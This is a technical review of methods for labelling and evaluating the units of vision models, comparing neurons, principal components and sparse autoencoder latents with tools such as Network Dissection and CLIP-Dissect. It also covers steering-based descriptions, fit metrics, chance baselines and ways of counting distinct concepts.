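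The fixed 0.5% restricts which concepts a unit can match. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 12.5%, as sky easily could in a set of landscapes, the IoU can't exceed 0.04 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. The IoU also can't exceed 0.04 for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, because most of the mask has to fall outside it. Leaving out images without labels in the category shifts these limits but doesn't remove them. A perfect detector for a rare, narrow concept may therefore get no label, which matters when comparing how specific each basis's concepts are.

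SAE latents need a small change to the rule. If a latent is zero at more than 99.5% of positions, its threshold T_k is also zero, so every pixel has a value of at least T_k and the mask covers the whole of every image. Requiring the value to be strictly greater than T_k solves this. For a principal component, the analyst computes a separate threshold for each pole.

### Image-text similarity

Outlining regions by hand is slow and fixes the vocabulary in advance. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the annotations with CLIP, which turns both images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, and gives an image and a text similar embeddings when they belong together. For N images and M words, they compute a matrix of inner products:

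P_ij = I_i · T_j

Here I_i is the embedding of image i, and T_j is the embedding of word j. Unit k's average activations on the N images form a vector q_k. The unit's label is the word whose column of P best matches q_k.

The measure of agreement makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the final layer of ResNet50, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. With ImageNet validation images and the class names as the vocabulary, cosine similarity found the right name for 15.9% of neurons. They suggest that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, was right for 95%. It first converts each row of P into probabilities p(t|x) that word t describes image x, and then computes

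score(t, k) = Σ_x log(1 + w_k(x)(p(t|x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

The weight w_k(x) is the assumed probability that image x illustrates the unit's concept. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all other images. An image with zero weight adds log 1 = 0, so only the top hundred images contribute to the sum. The last term lowers the score of words that suit many units.

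Two details of this formula affect comparisons between bases. First, if a latent activates on only 30 images, the other 70 in its top hundred are arbitrary images on which it is zero, yet they get almost full weight. Latents that activate on the fewest images therefore get the least reliable labels, unless the analyst sets the weights of the zero-activation images to zero. Second, Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) by averaging over the units of the layer being labelled, so a unit's score, and even its label, can change depending on which other units are in the batch. Estimating p(t) once from the units of all three bases would avoid this.

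The scores also depend on the version of CLIP. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on a late layer of a CLIP image encoder. In the appendix, they rescored the same SAE with seven image-text models, and the average score ranged from 0.154 to 0.220, so a cutoff chosen for one model may not mean the same for another.

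CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that none of the images show. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs without dogs or birds, Oikarinen and Weng identified the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Network Dissection would give all of these concepts an IoU of zero. But CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active, so it has more difficulty with low-level concepts.

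### The direction of a latent

An SAE trained on CLIP's own image embeddings allows a shortcut, which *Discover-then-Name* (2024) introduced. Since each latent has a direction in the same space as the text embeddings, the analyst can compare the two directly and needs no images:

label(i) = argmax over words v of cos(d_i, T_v)

where d_i is the latent's column in the decoder. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to SAEs with 6,144 to 24,576 latents, using common single words from image captions as the vocabulary. They accepted a label only if it met three conditions. The cosine had to exceed 0.42, it had to be at least twice the cosine of the second-best word, and each latent could keep only one word.

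The value 0.42 applies when the SAE's offset is not subtracted from the text embeddings. Subtracting it would match the decoder's directions, which describe departures from the offset, but it lowered the best cosines to about 0.15 to 0.2. They kept the offset because correct matches then scored above 0.42, and over 95% of words had the same best latent either way.

The table gives their counts for dictionaries of 6,144 latents. A higher λ or a lower K makes the code sparser. The Matryoshka SAE, which the paper proposes, trains with several values of K at once.

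| SAE | Cosine above 0.42 | Also one word per latent | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 3,308 | 874 | 97 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 896 | 217 | 29 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 351 | 77 | 8 |
| TopK, K = 32 | 4,081 | 1,021 | 216 |
| TopK, K = 64 | 3,797 | 873 | 238 |
| TopK, K = 256 | 943 | 168 | 134 |
| Matryoshka | 1,136 | 237 | 140 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that TopK SAEs yield 3 to 8 times as many interpretable latents as ReLU SAEs, and that sparsity therefore helps latents specialise. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which SAEs are compared. When all three conditions are applied, the ratio in the table ranges from 1.4 (134 to 97) to 30 (238 to 8). Without the requirement that the best word score twice as high as the next, the sparsest ReLU SAE has about as many interpretable latents as the TopK SAE with K = 64 (874 to 873).

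That requirement is questionable because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "bird" and "birdie", or "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A latent that responds perfectly to blue could have almost the same cosine with all three colour words and therefore fail the test. Adding latents did not help either. With K = 32, the number of latents that met all conditions went from 216 to 197 to 203 as the dictionary grew fourfold.

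Matching by direction also ignores the encoder, so a latent that never activates can still get a convincing name.

### Free descriptions and steering

A language model that accepts images can describe a unit without a word list. Researchers usually show it the images that activate the unit most and ask what they have in common. An older system, MILAN, learned to write such descriptions from human examples. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were often too general, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that responds to buses.

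The top images can also mislead because they share more than the unit's concept. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give the example of a latent for tangled branches, which a model described as a bird on a branch. Their alternative is steering, which means changing activations inside a model and observing the effect on its output. They feed a blank white image to the vision encoder of a model that can also write, add the latent's direction to the activation at every position,

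h ← h + α d_i

and ask the model what it sees. The strength α is the same for all latents, and they choose it on a validation set of 500.

To compare the methods, they generated images from each description and measured how often such an image activated the latent more than a random photograph did. For one layer of Gemma 3, this happened 79% of the time with descriptions from the top five images and 68% with descriptions from steering. Combining the two methods, by steering while the model processes the top images, raised the rate to 84%.

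Steering was less likely to confuse the background with the foreground. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active region. For 125 of these, the description from the top images named an animal when the latent responded to the background. Steering never made this mistake. Hiding the inactive parts of the images cut the number to 23, so a simpler method fixes much of the problem. The error is also probably rarer overall, since these 300 latents were selected for the largest differences.

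Labels from images show what activates a unit, while labels from steering show what the unit makes a later model describe. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how well the two agree. They set one latent at a time to a fixed value on a white image, had a model describe the result in one word, and compared that word with the latent's CLIP-Dissect label. About 39% of latents had an above-average CLIP-Dissect score, 44% had above-average agreement, and 19% had both, compared with the 17% expected if the two were unrelated. A high CLIP-Dissect score is therefore a poor predictor of whether steering will produce a similar word.

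### Which methods suit all three bases

CLIP-Dissect and descriptions of top images need only one number per image from each unit, so they work the same way for neurons, poles and latents, on any layer of any vision model. The analyst still has to exclude images on which a latent is zero. Network Dissection needs one number per position and works for all three kinds of unit with the strict inequality described above.

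Matching by direction is much more restricted because it requires a layer that shares its space with text embeddings. This rules out DINOv2 and the intermediate layers of CLIP. Where it is possible, it puts neurons at a disadvantage because a neuron's direction is a coordinate axis. The neuron's cosine with a word is therefore one coordinate of the word's embedding divided by the embedding's length. For the cosine to exceed 0.42, one coordinate out of 768 would have to account for about 18% of the squared length.

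Steering works with any direction, and adding or subtracting a principal component gives a label for each pole. But steering requires a language model that reads the vision model's output, and a single steering strength α is unlikely to suit both a rare latent and a component with large variance. If an analyst labels latents by direction and neurons by images, they can't tell whether a difference between the two comes from the bases or from the labelling.

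### How the vocabulary changes the count

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed vocabulary gives every unit a best-matching word, even if no word fits. Labeling therefore needs a cutoff, and it has to be the same for all bases, unlike the layer-by-layer averages that Dorszewski and colleagues used.

Kulkarni and colleagues labelled the same 65,536 latents with five vocabularies. VLG-CBM and DECIDER are concept lists from earlier papers that relate to ImageNet.

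| Vocabulary | Words | Words assigned to at least one latent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The number of concepts varies almost fivefold although the latents are identical. Kulkarni and colleagues interpret the shares as coverage and conclude that the SAE captures nearly all of Broden but fails to represent 27% to 45% of the ImageNet concepts. Neither conclusion is secure. They mention no minimum score for these counts, and if each of the 65,536 latents were given a random word from the list, the labels would cover practically all of Broden and 96% of the 20,000 English words. High coverage of a short list is therefore weak evidence that the latents match its concepts. A word may also be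 missing only because each latent that fits it fits a near-synonym slightly better.

A unit can get too broad a label, or none, when the vocabulary lacks a word for its concept. If the vocabulary contains "cat" but no breeds, CLIP-Dissect will probably label a unit for Siamese cats "cat". Network Dissection may give it no label, because a mask that covers only the Siamese cats has a low IoU with all cats. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit scores badly when its concept is absent from Broden. They saw this in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, where Broden had too few colour and texture words to describe most units. Among the units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in that layer, against 71% in the fifth.

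Oikarinen and Weng's test on ResNet50's final layer shows that the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the vocabulary they are chosen from. They used a separate text model to score how similar each label was to the true class name, with identical texts scoring 1. The average score was 0.42 with Broden's vocabulary, 0.53 with 20,000 English words and 0.97 with the class names themselves.

Synonyms, by contrast, inflate the count. If three units respond to slightly different blues, they may get the labels "blue", "blau" and "bleu" and count as three concepts. A basis with more units has more chances to produce such duplicates, so the error favours large dictionaries. In the Matryoshka paper's results for TopK with K = 32, 4,081 matches fell to 1,021 when each latent could keep only one word. Bau and colleagues reduced the problem in advance by merging synonyms and removing 29 overly general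 ones, such as "machine" for "car".

The choice of vocabulary can reverse a comparison, as in this example with 60 images, ten each of Siamese cats, tabby cats, poodles, beagles, cars and boats. Basis A has four broad units and basis B has four narrow ones, and each unit activates on exactly the images listed. The coarse vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "car" and "boat", and the fine one replaces "cat" and "dog" with the four breeds. The numbers in brackets are the IoU, counted in whole images.

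| Basis | Unit activates on | Best coarse word | Best fine word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all cats | cat (1.0) | Siamese or tabby (0.5) |
| A | all dogs | dog (1.0) | poodle or beagle (0.5) |
| A | cars | car (1.0) | car (1.0) |
| A | boats | boat (1.0) | boat (1.0) |
| B | Siamese cats | cat (0.5) | Siamese (1.0) |
| B | tabby cats | cat (0.5) | tabby (1.0) |
| B | poodles | dog (0.5) | poodle (1.0) |
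| B | beagles | dog (0.5) | beagle (1.0) |

With no cutoff, the coarse vocabulary gives four concepts for A and two for B, because "cat" and "dog" are each the label of two different units in B. The fine vocabulary gives four for each, although two of A's labels are wrong, since a unit for all cats now has the name of a breed. With a cutoff of 0.6, the coarse vocabulary gives four for A and none for B, while the fine one gives two for A and four for B. Combining the two vocabularies gives each basis four correct labels. A comparison of PCA with SAEs therefore needs words at several levels of specificity, or the vocabulary will favour whichever basis matches its level.

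### Best word for a unit, best unit for a word

So far, the matching has found the best word for each unit. It can also find the best unit for each word, which can give a different count. In the example, when basis B is matched against the combined vocabulary, the best units for "cat" are the Siamese and tabby units, tied at 0.5, but the best word for each of those units is its breed. With a cutoff of 0.4, starting from the units gives four concepts, while starting from the words gives six.

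Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain this by treating concepts and latents as the same kind of object. A concept is the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent is the set of inputs that activate it. They define two functions:

f(A) = the latents that are active on every input in A

g(M) = the inputs that activate every latent in M

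Suppose three latents are active on all tigers, and the third is also active on all cars. Given "tiger", f returns all three latents. Given only the third latent, g returns tigers and cars. Both answers are correct. Applying f and then g, written g(f(C)), gives the smallest region that a combination of latents can pick out and that contains all of concept C. If this region for "tiger" also contains every lion, then any combination of latents that is active on all tigers is also active on all lions.

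They used artificial two-dimensional data with overlapping concepts to test how often matching concepts to latents disagrees with matching latents to concepts. For each concept, they chose the latent or group of latents with the highest F1 score, which penalises both missed examples and false alarms. They then found the concept that best matched that latent or group. When the original concept's region contained another whole concept, this second concept differed from the original 83% of the time for ReLU SAEs and 80% for TopK SAEs. When the original concept lay inside another's region but contained no other concept, the two differed 2.5% and 4.8% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the new label was the other concept that lay most fully inside the original concept's region.

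If the same thing happens with photographs, starting from units will tend to give narrow names to the best available detectors of broad concepts, making the basis look more specific than it is. Starting from words is also biased, because it can credit one polysemantic unit with several concepts, so a basis may get a high count without separating those concepts.

Labelling units one at a time also misses concepts that only a group of latents identifies. On embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the best single latent of a ReLU SAE matched "tench", a fish, with an F1 of 0.446. Requiring five latents to be active together raised this to 0.768. TopK SAEs needed groups less often. For 12 of the 15 concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested in images and text, a single TopK latent gave the best score of all.

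### Concepts that nobody listed

A concept missing from a fixed vocabulary may be close to one that is in it. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model, Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word. The closest latents often represented something more like "this letter near the start", so the one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". An analyst with only the 26 first-letter concepts would call this a faulty "b" latent, but it might accurately represent a property that nobody had thought to list.

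Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding such concepts. They cite two large evaluations on language models in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a concept that researchers had specified in advance, or at steering the model towards it. Logistic regression on the original activations can detect a specified concept, and it has an advantage because an SAE's imperfect reconstruction discards information. SAEs did well when researchers used them to find concepts they had not specified, for example when they asked what makes people click on a headline.

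On this view, a closed vocabulary tests SAEs on the task that suits them least. Kulkarni and colleagues, by contrast, want users to be able to specify concepts, so they respond to the gaps in coverage by removing latents that score poorly and training new units for the missing words. That makes sense for controlling a model but not for comparing methods, because the count would then reflect the list the researchers supplied.

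The argument has two limits here. First, Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. Such a concept may be as ordinary as "surprise", so a broad enough vocabulary would contain many of them. Second, and more importantly, they contrast SAEs with methods that need a concept as input. PCA, like SAEs, needs no such input, so the argument gives no reason to expect SAEs to discover more than PCA does.

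An analyst could have the same language model describe the images that most activate each unit, without revealing which basis the unit came from. But free-form descriptions of the same concept rarely match word for word, so "Siamese cat" and "pale cat with a dark face" would count as two concepts until someone merged them.

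## Checking how well labels fit

Once every unit has a best-matching word, an analyst has to measure how well the word fits. An alignment score does this by comparing two columns of numbers with one entry per image. One column holds the unit's activations, and the other records whether the concept is present, according to annotations, human raters or another model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the evaluation procedures of 19 earlier studies have this form.

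A high score means that the unit tends to activate on images that contain the concept. The unit may still be responding to something that merely accompanies the concept, and the vision model may not use the unit at all. A low score is also ambiguous, because the vocabulary may lack the right word for what the unit responds to.

### Precision and recall

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, 40 of them poodles, and a latent activates on exactly those 40. If its label is "dog", its precision, the share of its active images that show the concept, is 1. Its recall, the share of the concept's images on which it activates, is only 0.04. The F1 score combines the two:

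F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The poodle latent has an F1 of 0.08. A broad unit that activates on 2,000 images, including every dog, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The broad unit is the better dog detector, but F1 gives the same ranking as IoU, since F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so it also gives low scores to narrow latents when the vocabulary has no word for their concepts. Precision alone doesn't show that "dog" is too broad a label for the poodle latent.

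Oikarinen and colleagues give an example of a unit tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Their paper swaps the two names because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, rather than the unit as a detector of the concept.

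### Scores from the top images

In the most common check, people look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label describes them. This measures precision at the unit's strongest activations. The label "animal" would fit the top images of both the pet unit and a poodle latent, so the check can't establish how specific a unit is. It also ignores weaker activations and images of the concept that don't activate the unit.

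Oikarinen and colleagues test the reliability of metrics by taking a concept that fits a unit and changing the concept's labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of the labels at random, which makes the concept too specific, and the extra-labels test adds labels, which makes it too general. A good metric's score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. The researchers consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

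The better-known AUC failed as a measure of fit because it can be high even when a label applies to few of a unit's top images. AUC is the probability that a random image with the labelled concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Suppose a unit's top 100 images out of 10,000 all fit one description, but the label applies to only ten images, chosen at random from those 100. On average, 45 of the 9,990 images without the concept rank above an image with it, so the AUC is still 0.995.

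Scoring the top images together with a few random ones also failed. If a tenth of all images show dogs, five random images contain no dog 59% of the time, and the score then can't show that "dog" is too broad a label for the poodle latent.

Having people judge every image is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one label for one neuron this way would cost about $600, with three raters per image. A small random sample may contain no example of a rare concept, so they mostly sample images on which the neuron's activation and the concept's estimated presence are both far from average. They estimate the concept's presence with SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. They then weight each sampled image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. This reduced the number of ratings needed for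 the same accuracy about thirtyfold.

Rater errors are also a problem for rare concepts. In a test by Oikarinen and colleagues, raters were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a rater with that error rate finds about nine of them and wrongly marks about 1,300 others. The researchers therefore combine ratings with Bayes' rule. If the prior probability that an image shows the concept is 1%, three "yes" ratings out of three raise it to 75%, but two out of three raise it only to 6%. A majority vote would count the image as a certain example in both cases. Using Bayes' rule cut the estimated cost of their study by another factor of five, and together the two methods reduced it from $108,000 to $720.

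### Thresholds and activation distributions

Computing F1 or IoU requires a rule for when a unit counts as active. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) count a latent as active when its value is above zero. This suits latents because most of them are exactly zero on any given image. But zero is the average value of a principal component, and the same rule would count the component as active on about half of all images.

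Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and a component ranks all of these above every other image. If half of all images score above zero, a threshold at zero gives the component a precision of 2% and an F1 of 0.04. A threshold at the top 1% of images gives it an F1 of 1. The zero threshold, which comes from the SAE literature, would therefore reject a component that detects the concept perfectly. Network Dissection counts the same fixed share of activations as active in every basis, which treats the bases alike but has the limits described earlier.

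Pearson correlation needs no threshold, but it also depends on how a unit's values are distributed. A latent that is 1 on the concept's images and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of 1 with the concept. If the component's values follow a normal distribution, its correlation can't exceed 0.27, even though it ranks every image of the concept above all the others. Setting the component's negative values to zero raises this limit to 0.39.

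AUPRC depends only on the ranking and gives both units a score of 1, so it is better suited to comparing bases. Another option is to choose the best threshold for each unit and concept on one set of images and compute F1 on another. A clear gap between "on" and "off" is arguably a real merit of latents, since it makes the absence of a concept easy to see. An analyst who values this gap should report it separately, because including it in the score makes it look as though the component missed the concept.

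### The best match among many

Any of these scores rises when an analyst keeps the best of many matches. Suppose no unit is related to a given concept, and chance scores are independent and normally distributed. Each unit then has a probability of about 0.00023 of scoring more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this probability to a layer with 768 neurons and an SAE with 12,288 latents.

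| | 768 units | 12,288 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected units above 3.5 standard deviations | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Probability of at least one | 16% | 94% |
| Average best score, in standard deviations | 3.2 | 3.9 |

If the layer represented none of the concepts in a 1,000-concept vocabulary, about 160 would still pass this cutoff for the neurons and about 940 for the SAE.

The same thing happens in a search for the word that best fits a unit. By chance alone, the best of 20,000 words would score about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Chance correlations over n images have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the best word would have a correlation of around 0.13 on 1,000 images and 0.04 on 10,000.

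Real scores are correlated because vocabularies contain near-synonyms and dictionaries contain near-duplicate latents, so there are fewer independent attempts than the calculation assumes. But chance scores for rarely active latents are also far from normally distributed, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a concept and a latent each occur in a random 10 of 10,000 images. They share at least one image about 1% of the time, and one shared image gives a correlation of about 0.1, or ten standard deviations. In a dictionary of 12,288 such latents, about 120 would reach this score by luck.

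An analyst can measure the chance level by shuffling the rows of concept labels among the images and leaving the activations unchanged. Each row stays whole, so that "dog" and "animal" still occur together. If the activations come from patches, all the labels from an image should move together, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. The analyst then reruns the entire matching procedure, including any search for thresholds, and records the best score for each concept. Repeating the shuffle and matching a few hundred times shows how high the best chance score tends to be for that basis.

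The 95th percentile of these scores can serve as a cutoff. In the normal example, it would be about 3.8 standard deviations for 768 units and 4.5 for 12,288. Setting the cutoff separately for each basis gives every basis the same risk of a false match. The common minimum score is still needed, because with enough images even a very weak match can exceed this cutoff.

A second safeguard, which Oikarinen and colleagues recommend, is to choose the labels on one set of images and score them on a held-out set. The score of a chance match falls to about zero on the held-out images, while a real match keeps most of its score. All patches of a photograph, and any near-copies of it, have to go into the same set.

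Neither check accounts for concepts that occur together, such as surfboards and waves. The permutation check is also easy to pass, because even random directions in a trained layer carry some information about the images. Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score, because they found that untrained SAEs matched annotated concepts better as the dictionary grew.

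### Editing the image

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether a latent responds to the concept or to its usual surroundings. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2, using two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

For each attribute, the matching procedure picks the latent with the highest F1 or builds a group of up to three latents. A group counts as active when any member is. The procedure builds a group by repeatedly adding the latent that best matches the images not yet covered, and it stops early if the group's F1 no longer rises. Groups consistently matched better than single latents, which fits the idea that SAEs split concepts. All the SAEs scored well below logistic regression on the original activations,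 so their latents recovered only part of the available information.

An image generator then changed one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After filtering, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. On each pair, a matched latent or group gets 1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. The final score is

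TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ_rem the average for the one it removes. A perfect result is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things. If a latent responds to waves, it may match "surfboard" with a high F1 because most surfboards in the photographs are at sea. When the surfboard disappears, the waves remain, the latent stays on and the pair contributes 0.

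The TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations on both datasets. It also flagged matches that would have passed on F1 alone. On CUB, the F1 of TopK dictionaries rose with size up to 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, F1 levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and beyond that the TAPAScore declined for three of the four SAE designs. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on CUB. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

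Klotz and colleagues conclude that very large dictionaries are less interpretable and that moderate sizes are best. However, the decline in measured interpretability may partly reflect greater specificity. Large dictionaries tend to have narrower latents, and a latent that responds only to striped bellies on sparrows would not respond when an edit gives a striped belly to a different bird.

The other reason is the threshold at zero. Most of their SAEs had 32 active latents per image, so an average latent was active on 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 and on 0.8% in one of 4,096. An average CUB attribute is present in about 10% of images, and an average latent would be active that often in a dictionary of about 312. Two of the designs had their highest F1 near that size, at 256 and 512 latents. Subtracting the untrained score may not remove this effect completely. Klotz and colleagues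 also varied the number of active latents and found that moderate sparsity worked best, but that result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The edits are also imperfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted. People had inspected every scene pair that was kept.

The experiment covered only SAEs, but it would also work for comparing them with principal components, because the same edited images can be used for every basis. An analyst would need to replace the on-off rule, and could instead measure how far each edit moves a unit's value, divided by the standard deviation of that value across ordinary images.

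### Similarity among activating images

The monosemanticity score, which compares the images that activate a unit, needs no labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. They use a separate image encoder to compute the cosine similarity s between every two images, and then average these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit:

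MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

Here ãₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and the sums run over all pairs of different images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. It can't have produced the published scores, some of which reach 1.00, because it would give a latent that is active on 1% of images a score of at most 0.0001.

To test the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. The study used 1,000 pairs of units and 71 participants, with three people judging each pair. The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than guessing, and rose steadily with the difference. For the largest differences, agreement was 93.5% according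 to the main text and 100% according to the appendix. Because people saw only top images, the study did not test weaker activations or whether a unit responds every time its concept appears.

The score is also a poor way to compare dense units with sparse ones. A neuron with normally distributed values gives nearly every image a rescaled activation of around 0.5. On 50,000 images, pairs in which both images are in the neuron's top 1% carry only about 0.03% of the total weight. Even if those 500 images were copies of one photograph, the score would rise by less than 0.0003. Pach and colleagues' results fit this calculation. The average score of CLIP's neurons was 0.0135 in all five layers tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the image encoder, the average was about 0.48 in every layer. These numbers seem to be little more than the average similarity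 between random images. A higher score for latents therefore shows mainly that they are sparse, and principal components would have the same disadvantage as neurons.

Very rare latents can also get extreme scores because their scores depend on so few images. If a latent is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of those two, so two nearly identical images give a score of almost 1. This may be why the best latent scored 1.00 in every layer once the dictionary had 64 latents per coordinate.

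Klotz and colleagues found that the average score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations, though they note that the score was designed for individual units.

### Predicting activations from a description

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from research on language models, based on the idea that a good description of a unit should be enough to predict where the unit activates. They split each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had an image-captioning model describe every square. A language model received the captions and activations for five of the unit's top images and wrote an explanation. It then predicted the activations on five other top images and five random ones, using only the explanation and those images' captions. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

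In a control on one SAE, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.354 to −0.014, so the predictions depend on the captions' content. But mixing top and random images is a form of the sampling that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, and it will often fail to detect that an explanation is too broad.

To check the procedure against people, Chiaburu and colleagues asked participants to do the same task with images in place of captions. The study covered two latents, one for branches and one for water, and 16 participants gave usable answers. Six of the 20 test images had no activation and were analysed separately. On the other 14, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' at r = 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the interval treats the images as independent although they come from only two latents.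 More importantly, the result shows at most that the same images are easy for people and for the model. Testing whether people also agree with the model about which latents are interpretable would require many more than two latents.

Captioning loses information too. The prompt specifies textures, shapes and colours in a close-up, and most of the words that recur in the explanations are generic. A caption for one sixteenth of a photograph is unlikely to identify a Siamese cat, so the test probably underrates narrow concepts. Scores also depend on the language model used to explain and predict, with the average for the same SAE ranging from 0.20 to 0.35. A low score may therefore come from the captions or the language model rather than the latent. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that newer models could work directly from the images.

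They used the test to see whether common measures of SAE quality agree. They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models and three datasets, and scored the 200 latents with the highest average activation in each. Every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance, but their average prediction scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

Chiaburu and colleagues then correlated seven measures across the 27 SAEs. Only three measures had correlations with one another stronger than 0.6 in either direction: the share of active latents, the distance of atoms from the nearest real activation, and the similarity of the two closest atoms. The monosemanticity score and the prediction score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. They conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that an SAE is interpretable.

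The conclusion is reasonable, but the lack of correlation with monosemanticity is weak evidence for it. Their monosemanticity scores use the printed formula, which gives low values to rarely active latents even when their images are similar. This probably also explains much of the gap, described earlier, between their patch SAEs and the whole-image SAEs of Pach and colleagues. The scores also depend heavily on the dataset. With the same SAE design on DINOv2, the score was 0.050 for CUB and 0.006 for ImageNet, presumably because photographs of birds resemble one another whatever a latent responds to. Comparing the measures latent by latent within one SAE would avoid this dataset effect.

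The measures even disagreed about whether an SAE improves on the layer's own neurons. On the final layer of DINOv2, with bird photographs, neurons had the higher monosemanticity score (0.060 against 0.050), but latents had the higher prediction score (0.35 against 0.28). The monosemanticity result is weak evidence because the printed formula favours dense units. The prediction scores are more informative for the final layer than for the earlier ones, where 127 to 181 neurons were left out because their actual and predicted activations were all zero. If the selection again began with 200 neurons, the layer 2 average covers only 19. The zeros probably arose because activations were converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with each unit's maximum set to 10, so one extreme value can reduce all of a neuron's ordinary activations to zero.

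## Counting distinct concepts and measuring their specificity

After labelling the units and checking the labels, an analyst has a table with a word and an alignment score for every unit. Counting the concepts in this table requires several choices, each of which can change which basis has the highest count. Specificity has to be measured separately because adding either broad or narrow concepts can raise the count.

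### The unique-concept count

The analyst first discards every label that scores below a threshold, which should be no lower than either the chance level for that basis or the common minimum for all bases. The analyst then merges synonyms using WordNet, a database of English words that groups synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" into sets called synsets and links each synset to broader and narrower ones. Merging should stop at the synset, because replacing "Siamese cat" with "cat" would erase the differences in specificity to be measured. The unique-concept count is the number of synsets that label at least one remaining unit.

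Comparing bases at a single score threshold can mislead, because the ranking may change with the threshold. For example, basis A might lead basis B by 500 concepts to 300 at a threshold of 0.2, but trail it by 50 to 150 at 0.4. Plotting the count against the threshold shows such reversals and whether a lead depends on weak matches.

The count also needs repeating over random seeds, since two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. The average count per run and the number of concepts that appear in every run are both useful. A large gap between them means that the SAEs find a similar number of concepts in each run, but many of the concepts vary between runs.

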